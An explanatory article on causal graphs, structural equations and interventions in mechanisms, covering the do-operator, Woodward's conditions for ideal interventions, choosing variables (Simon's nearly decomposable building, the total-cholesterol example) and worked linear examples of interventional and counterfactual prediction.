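# Causal graphs and structural equations for mechanisms: what intervening on one part shows about the others

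## Causal graphs, structural equations and interventions

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system affect one another. It usually consists of a set of equations, one for each quantity in the system, and a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Biologists, economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use such models to predict how changing one part of a system will affect the rest. They also use them to infer from experimental results how the parts are linked.

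### Mechanisms

The systems in question are often mechanisms, a word that philosophers of science have argued over since the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reprints five definitions from 1996 to 2005, which differ on whether a mechanism has to work regularly and whether it has to serve a function. Most writers now accept a minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts that are responsible for it through their activities, interactions and organisation.

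The greenhouse effect is an example of a mechanism. Its parts are the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. The sun emits visible and ultraviolet light, the Earth emits infrared, and certain gases in the atmosphere absorb the infrared. The parts are organised so that the atmosphere surrounds the Earth, and outgoing heat has to pass through those gases. Together these produce the phenomenon, which is that the Earth keeps some of the sun's heat. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap, whose weight is just the sum of the weights of its parts.

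The philosopher James Woodward's 2002 definition, one of the five, reads like a specification for a causal model. It requires each part to have a generalisation that stays true under interventions, and that an investigator could change each generalisation separately. The minimal definition leaves out this second requirement, called modularity, and experiments have to test whether a given mechanism meets it.

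### Variables, equations and arrows

To model a mechanism, one replaces its parts and activities with variables. A variable is anything that can take more than one value, such as the temperature of a room or whether a valve is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. The knob, the gas level and the flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the remaining variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

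```
Gas level   = Gas connected × Gas knob
Flame       = Gas level × Igniter
Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on
```

Each line is a structural equation. It gives the variable on the left as a function of its direct causes on the right, and it is meant to keep holding when someone sets those causes from outside. The equals sign therefore has a direction, unlike in ordinary algebra. With the igniter pressed, the second line reduces to Flame = Gas level, which can be rewritten in algebra as Gas level = Flame. The reversed equation is false as a causal claim, because lighting a fire in the tray does not open the gas line.

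The causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are its parents, so Gas connected and Gas knob are the parents of Gas level. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. The knob's descendants are the gas level, the flame and the state of the meat. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another. For example, there is no arrow from the knob to the meat because the knob affects the meat only through the gas and the flame. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. If Gas level were removed, the knob would become a direct cause of the flame. The graph holds less information than the equations because it shows which variables depend on which, but not how.

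No model includes everything. The grill needs oxygen, which the equations ignore on the assumption that there is always enough. Where the omitted influences vary, the modeller adds a noise term, written U with the variable's name, that stands for all the causes of a variable that the model leaves out. The general form is then

```
X = f(parents of X, U_X)
```

If two variables share a cause that is missing from the model, their noise terms are correlated, and many authors mark this with a double-headed arrow between the variables. The grill's graph has no loops. Models with feedback loops need extra conditions, because their equations may have no solution or more than one.

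What makes an equation structural is not its fit to the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows this with a pair of equations:

```
Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V
```

Substituting Y = aX + U into Z = bX + cY + V gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V), which no longer contains Y. Replacing the second equation with this one leaves the solutions unchanged, so the original and new pairs fit any record of X, Y and Z equally well. (In the new pair the noise terms are correlated, because U appears in both equations.) The two pairs make different predictions only when someone changes Y from outside. Z then changes by c for each unit of Y under the original equations, but does not change under the new ones.

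### The barometer and the storm

The standard example of this difference is a barometer. When air pressure drops, the barometer falls and a storm often follows, so low readings and storms go together. In equations:

```
Pressure  = U_Pressure
Barometer = f(Pressure, U_Barometer)
Storm     = g(Pressure, U_Storm)
```

Seeing a low barometer reading gives a person good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not. To represent the push, we replace the barometer's equation with "Barometer = low" and leave the other two equations unchanged. Neither of them contains the barometer, so pressure and storm take the values they would have had anyway. On the graph, the push removes the arrow from pressure to the barometer, which was part of the only connection between the reading and the storm.

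Modeling an intervention generally means replacing the equation of one variable, keeping the rest, and solving. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation became standard, writes the replacement as do(X = x). The probability of a storm given that the barometer is low, P(Storm | Barometer = low), is high, but the probability given that someone has set it low, P(Storm | do(Barometer = low)), is the ordinary probability of a storm.

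Observing a variable and intervening on it can lead to very different predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models gives the example of a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency causes her both to eat bananas and to get migraines. In the example, she has a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she doesn't. If she instead decides whether to eat one regardless of her potassium level, her chance of a migraine is 26% either way.

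When the target variable does have effects, intervening on it changes only its descendants, provided that the other equations still hold. Suppose everything on the grill is on and the knob is at 3, so that the meat comes out well done. Someone then fixes the flame at low, perhaps with kerosene and a match. The equation Flame = 1 replaces the flame's usual equation, and the meat comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3.

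### Hard, soft and shift interventions

Fixing a variable at a value is a hard intervention. There are gentler ones, and they differ in what becomes of the target's own equation:

```
Hard:   X = x
Soft:   X = g(parents of X, U_X)
Shift:  X = f(parents of X, U_X) + s
```

Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, define the first two kinds of intervention by adding a switch to the graph. The switch has no causes within the system and has a single arrow, which points at X. While it is off, the system runs as usual. When a hard intervention is on, every other arrow into X is removed and the switch alone determines the distribution of X, though the value of X can still vary from case to case. A randomised drug trial is a hard intervention because a coin toss decides who takes the drug, so age and wealth no longer affect who takes it.

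A soft intervention on X leaves the arrows in place but changes how X depends on its parents. For example, one parent might count for half as much as before. Some authors call this a "mechanism change", a name also recorded in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions*. A shift intervention is the mildest soft intervention because it keeps the old equation and only adds an amount to the result. Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of raising people's incomes by $10,000 a year. Each person's income still reflects education and family background as before, but is $10,000 higher.

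Researchers often choose soft interventions because they can't carry out hard ones. Assigning incomes at random would be enormously expensive and would leave some people with too little to live on. In other cases a hard intervention may be impossible in principle. Eberhardt and Scheines report an argument that this is true of mental states, since one can get a person to believe something but can hardly make the new belief independent of everything else the person believes.

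The drawback of a soft intervention is that it leaves existing correlations in place. If a small weight on a barometer's needle makes it always read ten units too low, the reading still follows the pressure. Among weighted barometers, the lowest readings therefore still go with storms, and comparing low readings with high ones would still wrongly suggest that the reading affects the weather. Comparing weighted with unweighted barometers shows that it doesn't, because storms are equally frequent in both groups.

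### When a manipulation counts as an ideal intervention

Replacing an equation on paper is easy. A real manipulation may do more than the new equation describes, and Woodward has set out conditions under which it does not. Call the manipulation I, its target X, and the outcome of interest Y. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability gives, an ideal intervention meets four conditions:

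1. I alone determines the value of X, and the usual causes of X have no say while it lasts.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, apart from those that lie on the way from I through X to Y.

The third condition excludes an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the barometer needle by hand to match, since the needle's position still correlates with storms. This case is a problem for the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who in 1993 tried to explain causation through what a free agent can bring about, because the correlation persists however free the experimenter's choice is. Using a randomising device to set the needle removes the correlation.

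Randomising does not prevent a breach of the second condition. Suppose a drug does nothing, but patients who receive a pill get better because they expect to. Even if a coin toss decides who gets the pill, recovery will be more common among those who took it. Giving the pill is a fat-handed intervention, meaning that it changes the outcome by a route that does not go through its target, the drug. Medical researchers avoid this by giving the control group a dummy pill, so that both groups have the same expectations and only the drug differs. Eberhardt and Scheines use "fat-hand" a little differently, for an intervention that moves two variables at once in a correlated way. This causes the same problem whenever the second variable affects the outcome.

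Because the conditions mention Y, the same manipulation can be clean for one outcome and fat-handed for another. Handing out the pill is fat-handed with respect to recovery, but it is probably clean with respect to the drug's concentration in the blood, because hope does not add drug to the blood.

Taken literally, the first condition excludes soft and shift interventions. The earlier version in Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) requires only that the change in X be entirely due to I, and a shift added to X's existing equation can satisfy that. This weaker condition seems enough for finding out whether X affects Y at all. If the shift affects Y only through X and is unrelated to Y's other causes, then a difference in Y between shifted and unshifted cases has to come through X.

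The conditions use causal terms, so they cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept. But this circularity does not make them useless, because applying them requires knowing how I came about and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y, which is what the experiment tests. Woodward accepts that testing some causal claims means taking others for granted. An experiment on one part of a mechanism is therefore only as good as the grounds for thinking that the manipulation could affect Y only through its target.

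### Two readings of "intervention"

Pearl and Woodward mean different things by "intervention". For Pearl, it is an operation on the model. It replaces the mechanism that determines X with a new one that sets X to the value x, and every other mechanism stays the same. His definition doesn't specify what could bring this about. For Woodward, an intervention is a possible event in the world, with its own causes and side effects. It can be a human act or a natural process with the right causal history. Woodward doesn't require it to be physically possible, as long as we can describe it coherently and have enough theory to work out what would follow.

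The two readings also lead to different notions of an effect. Pearl defines the causal effect of X on Y as the distribution Y would have under do(X = x). For the equation Y = aX + U, this is the distribution of ax + U, which includes the contribution of Y's other causes. On Woodward's reading, it is more natural to take the difference between two settings of X with U held fixed, a(x − x′), which isolates X's contribution.

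Pearl's definition is the one to use for calculation, because anyone who has the equations can write do(Flame = 1) and solve them. Woodward's conditions are for checking whether an experiment matches that calculation. Using kerosene may well produce a low flame and rare meat, as the equations imply, but it would be a poor test of how a low flame affects the taste, because the kerosene could also change the taste directly.

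### Origins

In 1921 the American geneticist Sewall Wright set out his path analysis, in which he drew the first causal graphs, with a coefficient on each arrow showing the strength of the influence. Economists supplied the idea of intervention. Trygve Haavelmo argued in 1943 that the equations of an economic model are claims about hypothetical experiments, and a year later he discussed their "autonomy", the degree to which one relation survives changes in the others. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold represented an intervention by deleting the equation for the variable being changed. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines applied this operation to graphs in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993) by removing arrows. Pearl's *Causality* (2000) combined graphs, equations and the do notation in one system, and Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) based a philosophical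 theory of causation and explanation on interventions. The core has changed little since, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of methods for learning causal graphs from data, still defines an intervention as replacing one or more of a model's equations.

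## Dividing a mechanism into parts and variables

The gas grill example started with the knob, the gas level and the flame already chosen as the things to measure. Anyone who models an unfamiliar system first has to decide which pieces to treat as units and which quantities describe them. A poor choice can make the effects of an intervention unpredictable, however much data there is.

### Strong links within parts, weak links between them

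The economist Herbert Simon gave an influential criterion for units in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He described a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Take two rooms, north and south, with two cubicles each, and suppose that heat flows at these invented rates:

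```
        N1      N2      S1      S2
N1      –       1       0.01    0
N2      1       –       0       0.01
S1      0.01    0       –       1
S2      0       0.01    1       –
```

An entry of 1 means that each degree of difference between two cubicles changes the temperature of each by 1 degree per hour. The entry is zero where two cubicles share no wall. The first row stands for the equation

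```
Change in N1 per hour = 1 × (N2 − N1) + 0.01 × (S1 − N1)
```

Simon called a matrix of this kind nearly decomposable, because the large entries form blocks along the diagonal and the rest are zero or small. If the rest were all zero, the building would simply be two separate systems. From four different starting temperatures, the equations give:

| Time | N1 | N2 | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
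| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 hours | 24.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 2 days | 21.9 | 21.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 10 days | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Within three hours each room reaches its own temperature, close to the average of its two cubicles, and the other room has hardly affected it. The two rooms then take days to even out. Simon's general result is that each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. In the building, this means a room depends on the other only through its average temperature.

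If someone warms N1 by 10 degrees at the start, both northern cubicles will be just under 5 degrees warmer three hours later than they would have been. Warming N2 by the same amount instead gives almost exactly the same result. Knowing only that an intervention raised the average of the north room by 5 degrees is therefore enough to predict its effect on tomorrow's temperatures, but not on those of the next ten minutes. Likewise, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures after the first few hours.

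A grouping that mixes rooms from different blocks does much worse. The average of N1 and S1 starts at 24 degrees and the average of N2 and S2 at 16. Within three hours both averages reach 20 and stay there, while the rooms still differ by more than nine degrees. A modeller using those two averages would conclude that the building had reached equilibrium.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that one can represent a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. Economists had long studied single markets as if the rest of the economy did not change, and this result gave them a justification for ignoring weak links.

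Simon acknowledged that very few of the systems one could write down are nearly decomposable. How many qualify depends on how small the modeller requires the "small" entries to be. He still thought such systems were common in nature, because complex things evolve much faster when they can be assembled from stable intermediate pieces. Even his own examples had exceptions. The economy looks nearly decomposable because the price of a good depends mostly on a few other prices and quantities, but household consumption has strong links to most of the other sectors and fits in no block.

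### Decomposition and localisation

Investigators usually start with decomposition and localisation rather than with a matrix. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described both strategies in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Decomposition divides a system into parts whose individual operations and connections account for the behaviour of the whole. Localisation assigns each operation to a particular place or component. Ross (2018), in *Causal Concepts in Biology*, describes the usual procedure as picking a system and a behaviour of interest, then "drilling down" to find the parts, where they are and how they interact.

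The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own life, as an example of dividing a mechanism into parts. A psychologist might divide it into encoding, storage and retrieval, and then divide encoding again if people encode the order of events differently from their location. A neuroscientist would then look for the brain region that carries out each process.

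Both strategies are working assumptions, and either can be false. In the less serious failure, the operation is real but has no single location, because its components are spread through the system. The variables may still be good ones, but each describes activity across many places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms treats localisation as a heuristic that investigators sometimes have to abandon.

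The problem is worse when no part of the system works even approximately on its own. In the building, this would happen if the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions, so that every 0.01 in the matrix became 1. The temperature of N1 would then depend on S1 as much as on N2, and grouping cubicles by room would be no better than grouping them across rooms. One could still remove a cubicle and study it alone, but its behaviour there would be a poor guide to its behaviour in the building. Critics of the mechanistic approach similarly argue that a list of an electronic circuit board's components and their connections can miss how the components behave together.

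In 1996, the philosopher Stuart Glennan required that it be possible in principle to take a part out of its mechanism and examine its properties elsewhere. This is probably too strict for biochemistry, since some parts in a chain of reactions exist only briefly while the chain is running.

The boundaries also depend on the question. Ross points out that scientists count something as a component because it helps to produce the effect they want to explain. A model of how the grill cooks meat can leave out the colour of the lid, but a model of how hot the grill gets in the sun should include it.

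### Total cholesterol, an ambiguous variable

Even with the right parts, one can describe them with the wrong quantities. The average temperature of a room works as a variable because, after a few hours, it makes no difference which cubicle the heat went into. Total cholesterol does not work in this way. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use a simplified example in which one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. In invented numbers:

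```
Total = LDL + HDL
Risk  = 2 × LDL − 1 × HDL
```

Increasing total cholesterol by 10 raises the risk by 20 if the whole increase is LDL, and lowers it by 10 if it is all HDL. An even split raises the risk by 5, and the risk stays the same if a third of the increase is LDL and the rest is HDL. No single coefficient for the effect of total cholesterol on risk fits all these results.

"Total = LDL + HDL" is a definition, so nobody can change total cholesterol without changing LDL or HDL. The usual way of modelling an intervention, which is to replace the variable's equation, therefore does not work here. If a modeller draws arrows from LDL and HDL to the total and then replaces the total's equation, LDL and HDL keep their old values, and the model predicts no change in risk, as if the total were only an effect of the two.

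Spirtes and Scheines themselves work with probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

By their figures for how common each level is, about 48% of the population has heart disease. Setting someone's total to medium could therefore greatly lower or greatly raise the risk. About 61% of people whose total is already medium have the disease, a rate that neither way of setting the total would produce.

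A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial drug produces a medium total through high HDL and low LDL, 10% of the patients get heart disease, and the results do not show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have led to a rate of 80%. Two flawless trials could therefore contradict each other, and Spirtes and Scheines think such hidden ambiguity may help explain why some experiments fail to repeat. Someone who did not know about the two components should answer "can't tell", while someone who did could give both figures or weight them by how likely each mixture is.

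Totals can still be good variables. In a second version of the example, both mixtures that make up a medium total give a 30% chance of heart disease, so it no longer matters how someone reaches that total. For linear equations, the condition is that the components have equal coefficients. If the risk were 2 × LDL + 2 × HDL, ten more points of cholesterol would add 20 to it, whatever the mix of LDL and HDL. A model with only the total would then give the same results as the detailed model for every intervention on the total, which is a simple case of causal abstraction.

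Even then, the total can remain ambiguous for other outcomes. In the same example, HDL affects a second disease, which 90% of people with high HDL have, compared with 20% of those with low HDL. The effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on the mixture. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* includes the outcome in its definition for this sort of reason. It counts an intervention as well-defined when the effect under study is itself well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify that effect.

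Allowing for ambiguous variables reduces what one can learn about causes from data. Spirtes and Scheines list twelve questions about whether changing one variable in their first example would change another. A search method can answer six of them if it assumes every variable is unambiguous, but only two if it doesn't. But some of the answers that depend on the assumption are wrong. For example, the method concludes that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the second disease, which is false whenever the change comes through HDL.

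### Mixing variables without losing information

A total hides its components. Other redescriptions lose nothing and can still cause trouble, as Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows with two particles that have no influence on each other. Call their positions P1 and P2, and define two new variables:

```
V = 2 × P1 + P2
W = P1 + 2 × P2
```

Anyone who knows V and W can work out both positions. If P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, then V is 7 and W is 8. Moving only the first particle changes both new variables. If it moves to 0, V becomes 3 and W becomes 6. Lowering V from 7 to 4 while keeping W at 8 requires moving both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4.

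The new variables can also mislead anyone who infers causes from correlations. If the positions are independent and have equal variance, V and W have a correlation of 0.8 because their definitions overlap, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Spirtes applies the same kind of mixing to a system in which one variable affects another without feedback. When the system's equilibrium equations are written in the mixed variables, each variable depends on the other, so the graph has a loop instead of a single arrow.

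For particles, positions seem to be the obvious variables because each belongs to a separate region of space. That argument does not apply to intelligence and personality, or to inflation and national income. Spirtes also asks whether researchers who combine thousands of tiny brain regions into larger ones have combined regions that do different things. The available actions sometimes favour the mixed variable. One drug may change only LDL, while another may change the total of LDL and HDL without changing the difference between them.

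### Testing whether something is a part

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed an experimental test for parts called mutual manipulability. Something is a component of a mechanism if it lies within the system, some ideal intervention on it changes the behaviour of the whole, and some ideal intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes it. To test whether the hippocampus, a brain region, is part of the mechanism by which a rat navigates a maze, one could silence the region and see whether the rat gets lost. One could also set a rat going in the maze and see whether activity in the region changes. Craver offered this only as a sufficient condition, because some things that are intuitively parts do not pass.

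The second experiment raises a problem. An ideal intervention on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. But if Y is a part of X, any intervention that changes X as a whole also changes some of its parts. Felipe Romero (2015) and Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) concluded that interventions on a whole are always fat-handed with respect to its parts, meaning that they affect the parts by such a route. They reasoned that an intervention that changes both the whole and a part could act on the part through the whole, on the whole through the part, or on each directly. Craver holds that wholes and parts do not cause changes in each other, which rules out the first two possibilities. The intervention must therefore act on both directly, so it is not ideal. If this is right, no experiment can meet Craver's condition as he stated it.

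Scientists carry out such experiments all the time, and Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, takes this as a sign that the objection is flawed. Someone who pushes a shopping trolley also moves the groceries with the same push, and Piccinini sees no second causal path that an experimenter would have to block. In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Beate Krickel replied that one can relax the definition of an ideal intervention to permit changes to the target's own parts. But then an experimenter has to know that the hippocampus is a part before counting the intervention as ideal, and the test was supposed to establish that it is a part.

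Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini (2017) responded by using inference to the best explanation instead. If every attempt to change the behaviour of the whole also changes the supposed part, and nobody manages to separate the two, they infer that the part helps to make up the whole. This avoids the circle, but the conclusion rests on repeated failures, so a cleverer experiment could overturn it.

Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich (2021) made a more practical revision. They describe the behaviour of the whole as a relation between an input and an output, and a component as something causally between the two:

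```
Input → Part → Output
```

The "top-down" experiment now changes the input and measures the part, and the "bottom-up" experiment changes the part and measures the output. Both test ordinary causal claims about separate things. On the grill, one turns the knob and watches the gas level, then changes the gas level and watches the meat. Mutual manipulability is still evidence that something lies between input and output, but it no longer defines what it is to be a part. This fits causal graphs well, because their arrows represent only causation and so cannot show that one thing is part of another.

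In the revised test, the second experiment should change the part by about as much as the input does. A rat's heart beats faster in a maze, and stopping the heart prevents the rat from finding its way out, so the heart seems to pass both experiments. But the maze speeds the heart up only slightly, while the second experiment stops it. If small changes in heart rate make no difference to the rat's route, the heart does not carry the maze's influence to the rat's choices.

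### Shapes and spatial fit

Some parts matter because of how they fit together in space, and Kaiser (2016) argues in *On the Limits of Causal Modeling* that causal graphs represent this badly. Her example is how transcription factors, proteins that control whether a gene is active, bind to one or a few specific DNA sequences among millions. They do so partly by forming chemical bonds with the DNA bases and partly by recognising the shape of the DNA, which may be bent, kinked or narrowed at the binding site.

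A graph of a protein binding to DNA can begin with the protein entering the cell nucleus and attaching loosely to the DNA. Arrows lead from there to variables for encounters between particular regions of the two molecules, and then to variables for particular bonds. Kaiser accepts that this graph captures the bonds, but it leaves out why the molecules fit together.

She considers two ways to add the missing information. The first is to write it into the definitions of the variables, so that a bond variable also specifies the neighbours and distances of the groups involved. The variables then become very hard to measure, and the description of the overall shape is split across dozens of definitions. The definitions would contain most of the explanation, and the arrows would add little.

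The second way is to add variables for the shapes themselves. A single variable for everything spatial would label the problem without solving it, while several separate variables would overlap in meaning. A particular folded shape requires a particular sequence of amino acids, so changing the sequence changes the shape at the same time. Likewise, calling the two molecules complementary just means that certain bonds can form between them. This overlap breaks the rule that variables in a causal graph must be conceptually independent, as does including total cholesterol alongside LDL and HDL.

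Woodward is less strict and allows spatial information to be added to a causal model to organise or refine it. Kaiser discusses only the strategies that seem most obvious to her, and does not claim to have proved that no graph could work. Her argument is also more about explanation than prediction. She agrees that the bend in the DNA counts as a cause of binding on Woodward's account, because removing it would prevent the binding. A model with the variable "bent or straight" can predict that result, but a biologist would still need a three-dimensional picture of the two molecules to show why the bend helps.

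### Checking a proposed set of variables

No general procedure yields the right variables. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's theory of explanation lacks effective constraints on them. As a result, she argues, it either cannot favour high-level explanations over low-level ones or goes too far in doing so. A modeller can still catch many bad choices with a few checks:

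1. Fix the outcome and the time scale before choosing the variables. Room averages are enough to predict next week's temperatures, but not those ten minutes from now.
2. Think of two ways to give a variable the same value, and ask whether the outcome would be the same. If possible, try both. When two drugs raise total cholesterol equally but have different effects on heart disease, either the total needs splitting or one of the drugs affects the disease by another route.
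3. Look for impossible combinations of values. Nobody can have an LDL of 150, an HDL of 50 and a total of 300, so the three should not all appear as separate causes. Philosophers dispute whether every equation in a model must be separately replaceable, but this weaker requirement concerns only what the variables mean.
4. List the manipulations that are actually available and the variables that each one moves. If every available drug changes LDL and HDL in the same proportion, experiments with those drugs cannot separate their effects.
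5. When two variables correlate and no cause seems to connect them, compare their definitions for overlap.
6. Estimate the links that cross the boundary of each supposed part. If they are about as strong as the links inside it, studying the part alone will give misleading results.
7. Check that the input changes each supposed part, and that changes of that size in the part affect the output.
8. Split a variable only if doing so would change a prediction. LDL particles themselves differ in size, but unless the sizes differ in their effect on the outcome, a model gains nothing by counting them separately.

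## Predicting what an intervention on one variable changes

Once each variable has an equation, one can predict the effect of an intervention as in the gas grill example, by replacing the target variable's equation and solving the rest with the noise terms unchanged. The equations are easiest to solve in causal order, with each variable after its direct causes. The effect is the difference between the resulting values and those in the undisturbed system.

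Three invented equations are enough to show how this works:

```
A = U_A
B = 2A + U_B
C = 3B − 4A + U_C
```

A affects C in two ways. It raises B, which raises C, and it also lowers C directly. Take a single case in which U_A is 1 and the other two noise terms are 0.5. Each intervention below raises its target by 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| do(A = 2) | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
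| do(B = 3.5) | 1 | 3.5 | 7 |
| do(C = 5) | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |

Raising A by 1 raises B by 2 and C by 2. Raising B by 1 raises C by 3 and does not change A. Setting C changes no other variable. Shift interventions that add 1 to each equation would have the same effects, as long as A did not change afterwards.

Solving in causal order shows why only descendants of the target can change. A variable other than the target keeps its equation and its noise term, so it can take a new value only if one of its parents does. Tracing the change back from parent to parent must eventually lead to the target.

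In a linear system like this one, one can also calculate a total effect from the graph by multiplying the coefficients along each route from cause to effect and adding the products. From A to C, the route through B contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the direct arrow contributes −4, so the total effect is 2. This method doesn't work for nonlinear equations, so one has to solve them for each intervention.

### Setting B and seeing B

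Now suppose that the noise terms vary from case to case, independently of one another, each with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone who records many cases without interfering will find that C is higher by only 1.4, on average, for each extra unit of B. This slope is the covariance of B and C (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of B:

```
Variance of B         = 2² × 1 + 1    = 5
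Covariance of A and B = 2 × 1         = 2
Covariance of B and C = 3 × 5 − 4 × 2 = 7
Slope of C on B       = 7 / 5         = 1.4
```

The slope is less than 3 because a high B is partly the result of a high A. For each extra unit of B, A is higher by 2/5 = 0.4 on average, which lowers C by 1.6. When someone sets B from outside, B carries no information about A, so their covariance is zero and C rises by the full 3 for each extra unit of B. The best guess for C is therefore 7 if we observe that B is 5, but 15 if someone sets B to 5.

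The same difference appears in the probabilities. Undisturbed, the probability of a set of values is a product with one factor per variable:

```
Seeing:     P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)
do(B = b):  P(A) × P(C given A and B = b)
```

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) gives the general rule, truncated factorisation. Intervening on a variable removes that variable's factor from the joint distribution and leaves the other factors unchanged.

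Observing that A has a certain value and setting A to that value lead to the same predictions about the other variables. Nothing in the model causes A, so cases with a high A differ from the rest only in A and its effects, and C is higher by 2 per unit of A either way. This isn't true of C. B is 0.5 higher on average in cases where C is one unit higher, but setting C does not change B.

Holding B constant also raises the variance of C, from 14 in the undisturbed system to 17, a change that doesn't show up in averages. Normally B rises with A and offsets A's direct effect on C. With B fixed, nothing offsets that effect, so C varies more even though one of its causes has stopped varying.

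Comparing only cases that have the same value of A gives the 3 without an experiment. A regression of C on B alone gives a coefficient of 1.4, while a regression on both A and B gives 3 for B and −4 for A. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) calls the distinction between regression coefficients and structural parameters fundamental. The coefficients in the second regression match the structural parameters only because the graph is right and the noise terms are independent.

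The data alone cannot confirm that the graph is right. Here is a rival model in which the arrow between A and B points the other way:

```
B = U_B
A = 0.4B + U_A
C = 3B − 4A + U_C
```

If the noise terms have variances of 5 for B, 0.2 for A and 1 for C, this model produces exactly the same distribution of A, B and C as the original. But it predicts that setting B one unit higher will raise C by 1.4 rather than 3, because A now responds to B and lowers C by 1.6. This difference comes from the assumed direction of an arrow, and a larger sample would not help to choose between the models.

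### What would have happened in a single case

Questions about interventions are usually about what will happen, often on average, while counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case that has already occurred. Suppose we observe A = 1, B = 2.5 and C = 4, and want to know what C would have been if B had been set to 0. The standard method has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

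Abduction means using the observations to work out the noise terms:

```
U_A = 1
U_B = 2.5 − 2 × 1           = 0.5
U_C = 4 − 3 × 2.5 + 4 × 1   = 0.5
```

The action is to replace B's equation with B = 0. The prediction is to solve the new equations with the old noise terms:

```
C = 3 × 0 − 4 × 1 + 0.5 = −3.5
```

Without the observations, the prediction for C under do(B = 0) would be 0, the average over all cases. Knowing that A was 1 would change it to −4. The remaining 0.5 comes from U_C.

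If the observations are incomplete, abduction gives a range of possible noise values and their probabilities. For example, someone who knew only that B was 2.5 would infer that A was 1 on average and expect C to have been about −4.

*Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model* (2017) traces this kind of analysis to work by Alexander Balke and Pearl in the mid-1990s. *Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Lübeck, applies it to a student called Joe. The model has the same graph as A, B and C, with encouragement affecting both homework and the exam score, and homework also affecting the score. Joe scored 1.5 on the model's scale. The slides use his recovered noise terms to calculate that he would have scored 1.9 if he had done twice as much homework.

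Setting B to 0 leaves A unchanged. Philosophers use the term backtracking for the inference that if B had been 0, A would probably have been lower too. This inference describes what the case would have looked like if B had reached 0 in the usual way. With U_B at 0.5, A would have had to be −0.25, and C would then have been 1.5 instead of −3.5.

Observational, interventional and counterfactual predictions all use parts of the same procedure. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that leaving out the action step gives a prediction from observation alone, and leaving out the abduction step gives the ordinary effect of an intervention.

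Counterfactuals need more information than interventions do, since they depend on what would stay the same if the case could run again. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a dice game, where one has to know whether the roll would have been the same if a player had moved differently. In a medical trial, suppose half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. Both models predict the same result for every trial that gives each patient one treatment. But a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug only if the first model is right.

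This problem does not arise in the A, B, C system, because each noise term is added and can therefore be calculated from the observations. Additive noise is an assumption about the equations, and it is stronger than the assumptions expressed by the graph.

### Routes that cancel

A descendant can change when someone intervenes on its ancestor, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the direct effect of A on C is −6 instead of −4. Substituting the equation for B gives:

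```
C = 3 × (2A + U_B) − 6A + U_C = 3U_B + U_C
```

Raising A by 1 raises B by 2, which adds 6 to C, but it also lowers C by 6 directly. The two effects cancel, so A drops out of the equation for C. Even a perfectly conducted experiment on A would find no effect on C, and A and C would be uncorrelated in ordinary data as well. Both routes are still real, and if someone held B fixed, raising A by 1 would lower C by 6.

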